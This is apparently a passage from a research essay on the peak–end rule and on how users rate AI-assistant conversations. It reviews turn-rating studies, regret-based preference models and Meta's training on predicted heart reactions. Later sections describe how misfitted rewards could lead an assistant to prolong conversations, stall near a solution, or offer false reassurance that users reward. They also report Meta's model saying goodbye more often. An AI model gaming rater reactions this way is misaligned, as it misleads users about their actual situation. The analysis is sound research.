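The correlations in the same trial give less support to the peak–end rule. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with mean pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with pain in the last three minutes and 0.32 with pain in the first three. Mean pain was the best single predictor, and pain at the end was hardly a better predictor than pain at the beginning. Redelmeier and colleagues don't give a correlation for peak and end combined, but it can't have been higher than about 0.55 unless patients with worse peaks tended to have milder endings.

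Duration correlated at only 0.10 with people's ratings, even though the questionnaire asked for "the total discomfort from the procedure". Longer procedures were no less painful per minute, so they involved more pain in total. This is particularly strong evidence for duration neglect because people who were asked for a total gave something much closer to an average.

### Peak–end scores against the mean

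*All’s well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from studies of the peak–end rule. Peak–end scores had a correlation of 0.58 with later evaluations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), so they explain about a third of the variation in people's judgements. They predicted those judgements better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the overall trend or how much the experience varied. Duration had essentially no effect.

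The peak and end did not clearly predict better than the mean. Alaybek and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (Alaybek, 2020), an earlier version of the analysis, also describes them as comparable and reports a correlation of 0.57. It is impressive that two moments predict a judgement about as well as the complete record does, but someone who knew only the mean would usually predict it equally well.

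The mean and the peak–end average are hard to separate because they are correlated. The peak and the end are part of the mean, and good experiences tend to be good throughout. Even in the earlier example of five independent replies worth 3, 6 or 9, the correlation is 0.58. It rises to 0.91 if each experience also has its own general level and these levels vary as much as the moments within an experience do. In that case, if people judged only by the mean, but inconsistently enough that their ratings correlated with it at 0.64, their ratings would correlate with the peak–end average at 0.58. This matches the figure in the meta-analysis, even though nobody in this example used the peak–end rule.

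This overlap depends on the mix of experiences. It shrinks when researchers change only the ending, as in the colonoscopy trial, so such randomised experiments are more informative than correlations across ordinary experiences.

Researchers can also put all the measures into one statistical model and check whether each improves the prediction. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, did this for a mentally demanding task. The mean, the peak and the end each explained some variation in remembered effort and discomfort that the others did not, while the total did not predict either. On this evidence people give the peak and the end more weight than other moments but don't ignore the rest, so a realistic rule might be

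remembered utility = a · mean + b · peak + c · end,

with weights a, b and c that depend on the situation. The strict peak–end rule sets a to zero.

Even an effect of the ending could be partly due to improvement. An unpleasant experience that ends well after a bad peak has been getting better, and Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) list many areas, from payments to holidays, in which researchers have found that people prefer improving sequences. Kahneman and colleagues also accept that the speed at which things get better or worse influences people's evaluations.

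### When the rule weakens

An ending seems to matter more if people think of it as the ending. Fredrickson tested this in her doctoral thesis, which she and Kahneman summarise. Participants talked to a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Some believed the third conversation would be the last, while others expected to continue on another day. Feelings during the third conversation corresponded closely to people's view of the whole relationship if they thought it was the last, but not if they expected to continue. Better memory for recent events doesn't easily explain this difference, because both groups had just had the same number of conversations.

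People's goals can also change how much each moment counts. Ziv Carmon and Kahneman had people wait in simulated queues and rate their feelings as they waited. People who joined an unusually short queue felt good for quite a while because they hoped to finish soon. If the queue then moved slowly, they eventually gave up that hope, and their overall evaluation reflected only their disappointment at the end. When people are waiting for a result, they often learn at the last moment whether they got it, so that moment may matter because of the result rather than because it comes last.

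The founding experiments covered seconds or minutes of one fairly uniform and often intense experience, whereas a day contains many different episodes. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes an earlier study, with samples from three countries, that asked people to reconstruct a day episode by episode. The average of their feelings, weighted by episode length, best predicted how they judged the day, and they largely ignored how it ended. The article also describes the evidence for the peak-end rule as weaker for everyday, less emotional episodes in general.

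*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* also cites research in which peaks and endings predicted evaluations after a short delay but lost influence as the delay grew, with the change somewhere between three and seven weeks. After that, people relied more on general knowledge about the kind of event than on memories of particular moments. Fredrickson and Kahneman may have seen the start of this effect within an hour. Students who ranked the films from memory placed the puppy higher and the waves lower than students who had known about the ranking while watching. The researchers suspect that students ranking from memory relied partly on the idea of each film, and that a playful puppy sounds nicer than a beach, regardless of how the films felt to watch.

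People may neglect duration even when they can look back at a record instead of relying on memory. Varey and Kahneman's participants had the complete series of ratings in writing and gave little weight to its length. Michael Liersch and Craig McKenzie reported in 2009 that the neglect disappeared when people saw such ratings as a graph, which makes an episode's length obvious. For people's own experiences, Fredrickson and Kahneman recommend cues tied to particular times, such as a video recording, so that people can partly relive an episode before they judge it.

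## Do users rate AI conversations by their best or last turns?

The original studies of the peak–end rule used films, cold water and colonoscopies. Conversations with an assistant differ because the user usually wants something from them, such as an answer or a recommendation. To test the rule on conversations, researchers need ratings of individual turns and of the whole conversation, so they can check which way of combining the turn ratings best predicts the overall rating.

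Three studies from 2021 and 2022 made this comparison using conversations between people in which one person had a role like an assistant's. A 2024 experiment used a real chatbot with scripted answers. These studies therefore provide little direct evidence about current assistants, whose answers are longer and can be wrong in ways that users don't notice.

### Early turns in search conversations

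In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), Chu, Ai and colleagues had 51 users bring their own questions to 25 people who imitated an AI search assistant, looking up answers with ordinary search engines and replying by chat. The study produced 1,131 usable conversations in Chinese over 45 days. After each one, the user rated every reply from 0 to 4, in order, and then rated the whole conversation.

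Chu and colleagues then paired conversations by the same user, one that the user had rated 3 or 4 overall and one rated 2 or lower. A rule for combining turn ratings ranks a pair correctly if it gives the higher-rated conversation the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. Comparing conversations by the same user avoids confusing good conversations with generous raters.

The rules were weighted averages of the turn ratings. For a conversation of T turns, the weight of turn t was

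w(t) = λ · exp[a(t − τ)²] / Σ exp[a(u − τ)²] + (1 − λ) / T,

where the sum runs over all turns u. If λ is 0, every turn counts equally. As λ grows, the weights depend more on position, with a and τ determining which positions count most. For example, with λ = 0.5, a = −0.5 and τ = 1, the three turns of a short conversation have weights of 0.45, 0.34 and 0.21. Changing τ to 3 reverses the order, so the formula can favour the end as easily as the beginning.

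Predictions were most accurate when early turns had more weight. The table shows how often a weighted average picked the better conversation of a pair.

| Who rated the turns | Equal weights | Weights by position |
|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| Outside annotators | 66.5% | 68.0% |

Chu and colleagues conclude that users focus more on the first turns when they judge a conversation, which is the opposite of what the peak–end rule predicts, but the evidence is weak. Each test set had 767 pairs, so the improvement with users' own ratings was about nine pairs and was not statistically significant. Weighting by position added only 0.4 percentage points when the rule also accounted for conversation length and the position of very short replies. Chu and colleagues also searched for the weights that worked best, which makes a flexible rule look better than it is, although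 position helped more than random numbers put through the same search.

The conversations were also short, averaging about three replies each, and the mean and the peak–end average make more similar predictions when there are fewer replies. In the earlier example of independent replies worth 3, 6 or 9, the two correlate at 0.58 over five replies and 0.75 over three.

Early turns may have mattered because people who come with a question often get the main answer in the first reply, and later turns deal with smaller follow-ups. The last reply may not contain any information. One of Chu and colleagues' examples of a helper's message is "My pleasure to help you", which would be the last turn of many polite conversations. If nearly all users give such a message the same rating, that rating can't help predict which conversations they liked.

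### The best turn

The clearest evidence that users rate conversations by their best turns comes from Liu, Zhou and Wilson (2021), in *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics*. They used the Wizard of Wikipedia collection, in which users rated whole conversations from −1 to 5 but did not rate single turns. They therefore scored each reply with METEOR, an automatic measure of how closely its wording matches a reference answer. They then combined the scores in several ways and checked how often each combination agreed with users' satisfaction.

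| Way of combining the turn scores | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 54.1% |
| Equal weights | 53.3% |
| More weight on later turns | 53.2% |
| More weight on earlier turns | 53.2% |
| Lowest score | 48.1% |
| Random score for the conversation | 43.2% |

Liu and colleagues recommend the highest score as a good choice for evaluating a whole conversation, but it beat equal weights by less than one percentage point, and they describe the differences between the methods as very minor. If ties count as failures, they also lower the random baseline. Two random whole numbers from −1 to 5 are equal one time in seven, so random scores would be right about 43 per cent of the time. A coin toss that never ties would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the highest score was only about four percentage points better than that.

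They also suggest that early replies may have less influence on satisfaction, because the method that gave later turns more weight was significantly better than random scores and the method that gave earlier turns more weight was not. But the two methods agreed with users 53.19 and 53.15 per cent of the time, and a gap of 0.04 points is no evidence that later turns matter more.

The study's main weakness is its use of METEOR. A reply can please the user without sharing many words with the reference answer, and Liu and colleagues found that METEOR was only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two single replies people preferred. The highest-scoring reply in a conversation may therefore not be the one the user enjoyed most. Longer conversations also tend to have a higher top score because they contain more replies. If people stay longer in conversations they like, the top score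 will predict satisfaction even if they don't remember any particular moment.

Satisfactory conversations were longer in Chu and colleagues' data, averaging 3.15 replies compared with 2.62 for unsatisfactory ones, but in Google's Cider Chat, conversations with negative sentiment were longer. A programmer may keep trying because the assistant keeps failing, while someone curious about a topic can just leave.

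Chu and colleagues also have some evidence that very good replies count for more than they would in a plain average. They tried replacing the ratings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with other numbers before averaging them, and 1, 4, 4, 20 and 60 worked best. A conversation with replies rated 4 and 1 then gets (60 + 4)/2 = 32, while one with two replies rated 3 gets only 20. A plain average would rank the second conversation higher, at 3 against 2.5. The new numbers raised accuracy from 86.6 to 87.1 per cent when applied to users' own ratings.

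This would be a peak effect if the original ratings were evenly spaced, but they may not be. The difference between a satisfactory reply and a highly satisfactory one may be larger than the difference between two bad ones. In that case, someone who gave every reply equal weight would produce the same pattern. As with the position weights, Chu and colleagues chose the numbers by searching for those that worked best, and the improvement is about four pairs in 767.

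### Does the last turn matter because it is last?

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, report that a successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall impression more than earlier turns did. They studied 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. For each conversation, five paid annotators rated three selected replies for relevance and interest, then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The annotators could not go back and change their reply ratings.

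Siro and colleagues don't give a figure for the effect of the final turn, but they say it agrees with earlier findings by Julia Kiseleva and colleagues on intelligent assistants and by Jiqun Liu and Fangyuan Han on search. They also sorted the annotators' written explanations by theme. Among the themes they hadn't already asked about, success in the last interaction was the most common, at 10.8 per cent. However, they define this theme as the system improving over time, so some of these annotators may have been rewarding improvement rather than a good ending.

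The final turn of such a conversation also contains the result. The person asking for a film describes their tastes, rejects a few suggestions and leaves when one appeals to them. An annotator who cares only about whether this person found a film will give high ratings to conversations with a good last turn, regardless of how memory works. The other figures fit this explanation well:

- Whether the person finally accepted a suggestion correlated with the overall rating at 0.83. The relevance of the three selected replies, averaged, correlated with it at only 0.56.
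- Of the conversations that did not produce a suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges, 64 per cent were still satisfactory overall. According to the annotators' comments, a slow start didn't matter much as long as a suggestion came eventually.
- Of the replies that annotators considered irrelevant, 43 per cent came from conversations that they found satisfactory. For relevant replies, the figure was 96 per cent.

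The choice of when to leave also makes last turns unusual. Chu and colleagues built a model of this choice, which assumes that users continue only if they still have patience and don't yet have what they want:

P(user continues) = p · (1 − s),

where p is the probability that the user still has patience and s the probability that the user is already satisfied. Suppose p is always 0.9, and s is 0.7 after a good reply but 0.1 after a weak one. The user then leaves after 73 per cent of good replies and 19 per cent of weak ones. If the assistant gives good and weak replies equally often, 79 per cent of last replies will be good. The last reply is therefore informative about whether the user left satisfied or gave up, even if users give it no extra weight when they look back.

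When Chu and colleagues applied this model to the outside annotators' turn ratings, it picked the better conversation 70.1 per cent of the time, more often than any of the weighted averages. With the users' own ratings, it was not significantly better than a simple rule. A user's decision to stay or leave thus seems to contain information about satisfaction that outside annotators miss when they read the replies.

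The need for an answer could also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about which turns matter. In a search conversation, the main answer often comes early, and Chu and colleagues found that early turns predicted satisfaction slightly better. In a conversation about films, the useful suggestion comes after the user has described their tastes, and Siro and colleagues found that the final turn counted for more. Both results make sense if people mainly care about the turn with the answer, wherever it comes. But the studies also differ in language, task and raters, so this is only a plausible explanation.

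### Moving a failure from the start to the end

An experiment can separate the position of a turn from what happens in it. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) asked 257 people in the UK to complete three tasks with a fictitious bank's chatbot. About half had higher-stakes tasks, such as reporting an unknown transaction, and the rest had more routine ones, such as scheduling automatic payments.

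For most participants, the chatbot failed at one of the tasks. It misunderstood the request, asked the participant to rephrase it, and then said it couldn't help. Within each set of tasks, the failure always occurred on the same task, which came first, second or third depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. In a fourth group, the chatbot didn't fail. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they could depend on the chatbot for that task, and at the end they rated their overall trust in it.

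The stakes made no significant difference to overall trust, so the table combines the two sets of tasks. Its last three columns show what the overall rating would have been if people had applied a simple rule to their ratings of the three tasks.

| When the chatbot failed | Overall trust | Mean of the tasks | Last task alone | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
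| First task | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Second task | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Third task | 3.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A failure in the last task lowered overall trust by 1.7 points, twice as much as a failure in the first task. The three groups with a failure each had one failure and two successes, so the number of failures can't explain the difference. This comparison is better evidence that endings matter than any of the correlations above.

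Still, the mean predicts overall trust much better than the other two rules. When the failure came last, it is off by 0.6 points, while the average of worst and last is off by 2.3. Weights of roughly 0.28, 0.28 and 0.43 for the three tasks would reproduce the difference between an early and a late failure, which would mean people gave the last task about one and a half times as much weight as each of the others.

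The failure seems to have felt about equally bad whenever it happened. Participants rated how pleasant they felt from 1 to 9. These ratings fell by about two to three points after a failure, with no significant difference between the groups, and went back up after the next successful task. Trust ratings for the failed task were also about the same in every position, between 1.0 and 1.2. (One table gives much higher figures for failures in the third task, but they are identical to the overall trust ratings and are probably a mistake.) The timing of the failure affected the overall rating more than how participants felt at the time, as the peak–end rule would predict.

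Følstad and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may remember a recent failure more easily, in which case the effect should fade with time. Or each success after a failure may repair people's trust by showing them that the chatbot is competent. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone gave the overall rating straight after the third task.

The experiment also measured trust rather than satisfaction. People rating their trust in a chatbot are predicting how it will behave, and a recent failure may be more relevant to that prediction than an earlier one. Someone could therefore trust the chatbot less after a late failure without remembering the whole conversation as worse. Each failure was also obvious and affected an entire task, so the result may not apply to a single weak reply or to a mistake the user only discovers the next day.

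### How much can the turn ratings be trusted?

Tests of this kind depend on reliable ratings of individual turns. For some of their conversations, Chu and colleagues had groups of three trained annotators rate the replies from the user's point of view. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance. For ratings on the scale from 0 to 4, kappa was −0.13 for both single turns and whole conversations.

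This is partly because annotators found it hard to tell satisfactory replies from highly satisfactory ones. When Chu and colleagues reduced the scale to satisfied and unsatisfied, kappa rose to 0.28 for turns and 0.17 for conversations. In more than 85 per cent of cases, at least two of the three annotators gave the same rating, and the third was at most one grade away. The annotators therefore rarely disagreed by much, but a test of which turns matter depends on small differences between replies.

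Getting the annotators to agree didn't make them much better at guessing what users thought. After two rounds in which they could revise their ratings, their agreement on whole conversations (kappa) rose from −0.13 to 0.40, but the share of conversations for which their combined rating exactly matched the user's rose only from 33 to 36 per cent. Users who gave much lower ratings than the annotators most often complained that a reply was too short to be useful. Some instead found replies too long, and a few objected to slow responses or an aggressive tone.

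Who rated the turns also mattered far more than how the turns were weighted. In the comparison of pairs, using users' own ratings instead of outside annotators' raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while weighting turns by position raised it by one or two. A developer who wants to predict user satisfaction would gain much more from asking users about each reply than from choosing the right formula to combine annotators' ratings.

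Unreliable ratings also hurt rules that rely on a single turn more than rules that average several. Suppose quality varies as much between conversations as it does between turns within a conversation, and rating error has as much variance as both combined. Error then accounts for half the variance in the last turn's rating, but only a third of the variance in the average of three turns' ratings. The average could therefore predict satisfaction better even if users gave more weight to the ending. The highest rating is also often the one that error inflated most.

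Another difficulty is that people rated the parts of a conversation before the whole. Chu and colleagues suspect that users referred back to their turn ratings when they judged the conversation. This may have encouraged them to average, which might explain why a simple average was already right in almost 87 per cent of pairs. Siro's annotators and Følstad's participants also rated the parts first. Someone who presses thumbs-up in an ordinary chat hasn't first rated every reply, so their overall impression may depend more on whatever comes to mind. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem because nobody in their study rated the turns, but that is also why they had to rely on METEOR.

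### Ratings from users of language models

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark uses conversations that are closer to current use. Real users planned meals, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill with an assistant, then rated individual replies and gave reasons for low ratings. Wang and colleagues write that a few key turns may dominate the final experience, but they don't test this. In their main analysis, they predict the rating of each turn, not of the whole conversation.

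As a supplementary check, they use another dataset, URS, in which people rated whole sessions instead of individual turns. The two datasets can't show how users combine their impressions, because neither has both kinds of rating for the same conversation. Adding an overall rating to a study like Wang and colleagues' would help, especially if only some users also rated each turn. Researchers could then check whether rating the turns changes how people judge the whole. They would also need to randomize where the weakest reply appears, as Følstad and colleagues did with scripted failures, because users who decide when to leave will often do so just after getting what they wanted.

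## Is it a mistake to give the ending more weight?

People trusted Følstad and colleagues' bank chatbot less if it failed at the last task than if it failed at the first. People can have a good reason to give the ending extra weight in their ratings, because where an episode stops affects what can happen next. Someone who has watched the first 20 moves of a chess game and wants to know who will win should look at the current position rather than the average quality of the moves. Similarly, a programmer whose code finally runs is better off than one whose code has just broken again.

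This defence of endings is about the situation an episode leaves someone in, while the peak–end rule is about how the last moment felt. A good outcome and a good last moment often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one a rating reflects.

### Two cars near a wall

The sum-of-rewards assumption counts only the rewards collected during an episode, not where the episode stops. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) criticises it with an example of two short clips of a fast car. The first clip stops just before the car hits a brick wall. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip's rewards add up to 0 because nothing bad has happened yet, while the second clip loses points for the scrape. Someone who judged by the sum would therefore prefer the first clip, even though its car is about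 to crash.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret* instead, meaning how far an episode fell short of the best that was possible from its starting point. Let V(s) be the total reward that a perfect driver could still collect from situation s. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − [ Σr + V(end) ],

where Σr is the sum of the rewards in the clip. The probability that someone prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁), whereas under the sum-of-rewards model it is σ(Σr₁ − Σr₂).

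Suppose a scrape costs 1 point and a crash costs 10.

| Clip | V(start) | Σr | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum-of-rewards model predicts that 73 per cent of people would prefer the car heading for the wall, while the regret model predicts that almost everyone would prefer the escape. The escaping driver has no regret because a scrape was the best available result. By the same logic, a judge wouldn't blame an assistant for failing to recover a file that was already unrecoverable when the conversation began.

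When luck plays a part, the model judges decisions by their average results:

regret = Σ [ V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the total reward to expect, on average, after taking action aₜ in situation sₜ and acting perfectly from then on. Buying a lottery ticket is therefore a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Users who rate an assistant may not be so principled. If it guesses the title of a half-remembered novel and happens to be right, they will probably press thumbs-up, however poor the odds were.

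### What people preferred in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants learned a game in which a van drives across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars of game money, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Either event ends the game. Each move costs 1 dollar, or 2 on brick, and some squares contain a coin worth 1 dollar or a roadblock that costs 1. After playing, the participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long.

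Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well, a more selective group than chatbot users.

People clearly cared where the van ended up. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, they tended to prefer the clip that had improved the van's position more, with a correlation of about 0.3. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because each clip was only three moves long and people saw the two side by side.

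Knox and colleagues also fitted a model that estimates from the data how much people care about the start, the rewards and the end. The table gives each weight relative to the weight on rewards.

| Model | Value of the start | Rewards along the way | Value of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewards plus final state | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

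People gave the value of a clip's end almost exactly the weight it has in the regret model, and the value of its start about half as much. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another model between the sum and regret models, because people may prefer a clip for the value of its last state and action.

None of these models predicted individual choices very well. The average loss was 0.62 for the sum-of-rewards model, 0.57 for the regret model and 0.55 for the fitted model, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. This means the models gave people's actual choices a typical probability of roughly 54, 56 and 58 per cent. The losses were high partly because participants could answer "same", and no model can score better than a coin toss on those pairs. The researchers also chose many pairs because the sum-of-rewards and regret models disagree on them, so the gap between those two models may be smaller on ordinary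 pairs.

The choice of model made more difference when the researchers used the preferences to train a driver. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the sum-of-rewards model did, and with about 180 or more, both always produced it. But this comparison includes extra clips that the researchers collected solely to help the sum-of-rewards model. On the original 1,437 preferences, the regret model scored 0.999 and the sum-of-rewards model scored −12.7, where 1 is perfect driving and 0 is driving at random.

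It did so badly because the two clips in each original pair contained the same number of moves before any ending. Adding a constant to the reward for every move then changes both totals equally, so the preferences can't show whether an extra move costs money or earns it, and a van that earns money for every move has no reason to arrive. The extra clips resolved the ambiguity because some of them ended early. Conversations also vary in length, so training on comparisons of equally long conversations could produce a model that drags them out or cuts them short.

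### Adding what the judge expects to happen next

The regret model assumes that people know what the best action would have been. Users often ask an assistant for help precisely because they don't. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore propose a score that uses the judge's own expectations, whether or not these are correct:

score = Σr + V(end),

where V(end) is now the total reward that the judge expects from that point on. They call this the *bootstrapped return*.

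In one of their examples, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and every step carries a small penalty. One clip shows a single step to the left, away from the treasure, and the other shows two steps that bring the robot closer. Most people would prefer the two steps, even though they carry a larger total penalty. But someone who believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right would prefer the single step, because it looks like a shortcut.

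If the belief is wrong, a developer who fits the regret model will conclude that this person likes the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy's model has separate functions for rewards and expectations, so the mistaken belief ends up in V and the reward still describes the person's goal. In their chess example, a judge may usually prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, even though the judge's goal is to win.

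In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, the method recovered the same goal from two judges, only one of whom believed that the robot could pass through walls. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more when expectations influenced the choices more strongly. The judges were simulated and followed the formula that the method assumes. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, a version of this score based on perfect play was never better than regret for training a driver, and sometimes worse.

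### When the wrong model does harm

Developers usually fit the sum-of-rewards model whatever rule people actually follow. Marklund and Van Roy worked out which combinations of rule and model would still recover people's goals with unlimited data:

| How people judge | Fitted as sum of rewards | Fitted as regret | Fitted as rewards plus final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | yes | not always | yes |
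| Regret | if their beliefs are correct | if their beliefs are correct | if their beliefs are correct |
| Rewards plus final state | not always | not always | yes |

Here is an example of how the error in the bottom left corner arises. Suppose one action is worth 0 and leads to a situation that the judge values at 1, while another is worth 0.5 and leads to one valued at −1. The judge scores them 1 and −0.5, so usually prefers the first action, even though it is worth less in itself. A developer who knows nothing about the judge's expectations will give that action the higher reward.

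This can be harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the case where people judge by regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best possible, but developers fit a model that assumes they judge by the sum of rewards. The fitted "reward" for an action is then its *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for every other action. A system that maximises the total of these scores still learns the best behaviour, because it can only reach a total of 0 by choosing the best action every time. It may also learn faster, since each score already takes the long-term consequences into account.

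But comparisons don't guarantee that the best action gets exactly 0. Suppose the best reply to every message in a chat gets 0.5 instead. Five perfect replies earn 2.5 points and ten earn 5, which encourages the model to prolong the conversation. A score of −0.5 would encourage it to end the conversation early. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. In 75 of them, adding up the scores led to different results from choosing the highest-scoring action. They correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 73 of those, based on whether the system could earn points by moving in a loop.

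Most chat training avoids this problem, perhaps by luck. Developers typically compare replies to the same message and train the model to give a high-scoring reply, without adding up scores over later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that leaving out later scores is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, since rewards are supposed to accumulate. It makes sense if people judge by regret, because a reply's score then already reflects how it affects the rest of the conversation.

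*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that the error can also be disastrous. Its example has three situations: a waiting state worth 0, an intermediate step worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. After reaching the goal, the system returns to the waiting state and usually stays there for a long time. The best strategy is to pass through the intermediate step whenever possible. People value that step highly because it leads to the goal. But if developers mistake this value for a reward, the system stays at the intermediate step forever and receives −1 per time step on average, the worst possible result.

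Even a slight confusion is enough to make staying put earn more reward than going for the goal. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the fitted reward for the intermediate step is M/20. Going for the goal then earns about M/100 per step, while staying put earns M/20, about five times as much.

The two papers reach different conclusions because they consider different fitted rewards. Optimal advantage subtracts the value of the state in which an action starts, so a system gains nothing by staying in a promising state. Marklund and colleagues attach the reward to the state itself, so the system collects it again at every step it stays there. They prove their result only for this example, but expect similar problems wherever large rewards are rare and a system can remain in a promising but unrewarding state. Some conversations fit that description, because an assistant can solve a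 problem only once but can tell the user for many turns that they are close to a solution.

### Solved problems and warm goodbyes

In a game, there is nothing left to earn after the end. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a paper on training raters to follow a chosen model, restates that regret and the sum of rewards predict the same preferences between two such episodes if they also have the same starting point and actions have predictable results. A conversation that mattered only while it lasted would be like such a game, and its ending would deserve no extra weight. The case for giving the ending more weight therefore depends on what the user can do after closing the chat.

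In many conversations, the result at the end is the whole point. The users who got film recommendations in Siro and colleagues' data wanted something to watch, so it is reasonable that their overall ratings depended heavily on whether they accepted a suggestion. The same applies to users who come for working code or to find out which form to send and where. An ending can also be valuable but unpleasant, such as when the assistant warns a user about an expensive clause in a contract they were about to sign.

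A warm farewell usually doesn't change V(end). If the assistant repairs a spreadsheet formula and then wishes the user a wonderful evening, the formula works as well as it did before the farewell. A judge can count any pleasure the user takes in the good wishes once, as part of Σr, but the defence gives no reason to count it more than a friendly sentence in the second turn. Emotional support may be an exception, because the user's mood afterwards is part of the result. Even then, the farewell would have to improve that mood beyond the end of the conversation.

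The endings in the classic experiments are more like the farewell than the formula. In the cold-water study, both trials ended with the hand out of the water, so the slightly warmer last 30 seconds gave the students no lasting advantage. The milder ending of the colonoscopies wasn't meant to improve the patients' health either. In the chatbot study, participants ended up with the same tasks completed whether the failure came early or late, so their final situation can't explain why a late failure reduced trust more.

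Users also judge their situation by what they believe about it, and those beliefs can be wrong.

| Last turn | How it feels | What the user expects | The user's actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula that works | pleasant | better | better |
| A warning about an expensive clause | unpleasant | worse | better |
| "That should fix it", about code that still fails | pleasant | better | unchanged |
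| A warm goodbye | pleasant | unchanged | unchanged |

A user who rates a conversation right after it ends may therefore reward false reassurance and punish a useful warning, even without any bias towards endings. Fitting Marklund and Van Roy's model could in principle separate what the user wants from what they mistakenly expect, but it would need many comparisons, and a thumbs-up alone provides none.

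Even if a good outcome deserves a high rating, the last reply may not deserve the credit. Suppose a user's chances of getting a working formula, scored from 0 to 10, start at 2. They rise to 6 when the assistant asks a question that reveals the cause of the error, rise to 9 when it supplies the formula, and stay at 9 when it says goodbye. The question contributed 4 points, the formula 3 and the goodbye none. If the user presses thumbs-up under the goodbye, a developer who credits only the rated reply, as in Meta's data for hearts, gives the goodbye all the credit.

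### What would tell the two apart

In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues held the difference in rewards between two clips constant and checked whether people still cared how much each clip had improved the van's position. Researchers could do the reverse with conversations, keeping the final situation the same while changing the order of the turns. Suppose a user asks two unrelated questions, and the assistant answers one well and the other badly. The user leaves with the same two answers in either order. If the ending matters only because of where it leaves the user, the order should not affect the overall rating. If ratings are higher when the good answer comes last, users are giving weight to position itself. Følstad and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but measured trust instead of satisfaction.

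A company could test whether farewells raise ratings by randomly adding a friendly sentence to the second reply, the last reply or neither in ordinary conversations. Randomisation is necessary because satisfied users tend to say thank you, which prompts a warm reply, so farewells and high ratings would go together even if farewells had no effect. If ratings rose slightly wherever the sentence appeared, that would just mean that people like friendliness. If they rose more when it came at the end, but users were no more likely to keep the code and no less likely to return with the same problem, the extra weight on the ending would not reflect how well the assistant helped.

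## What did companies find when they trained on users' reactions?

Meta ran a live test of three versions of its Meta AI assistant, which differed only in the weight that training gave to P[Love], the predicted chance that a user gives a reply a heart. Han and colleagues report that the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent with no weight on hearts to 2.0 per cent with a weight of 0.1 and 2.8 per cent with a weight of 0.3. The figures show that an assistant can learn to say goodbye more often when users tend to react as they leave, though the researchers weren't testing whether farewells raise ratings.

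### Hearts in Meta AI

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They admit that such a choice often begins with "vibes". They chose hearts because hearts predicted retention slightly better than thumbs-ups did. When they read the data by hand, they found that users typically gave hearts to encouraging messages, messages that seemed to end the conversation on a positive note, and factual answers that looked correct.

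The reward model often gave its highest scores to emotional replies and farewells, and it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues therefore expected the model to improve only the assistant's tone and style.

Before training the assistant on P[Love], Meta checked it against ten earlier models. The average P[Love] score of each model's replies correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave that model hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those ten models to earn hearts, and scores usually become less reliable once a model is trained on them. This seems to have happened mildly here, since the average scores of the two new versions were 18 and 33 per cent above the baseline, but users gave them only 9.7 and 28 per cent more hearts.

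| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
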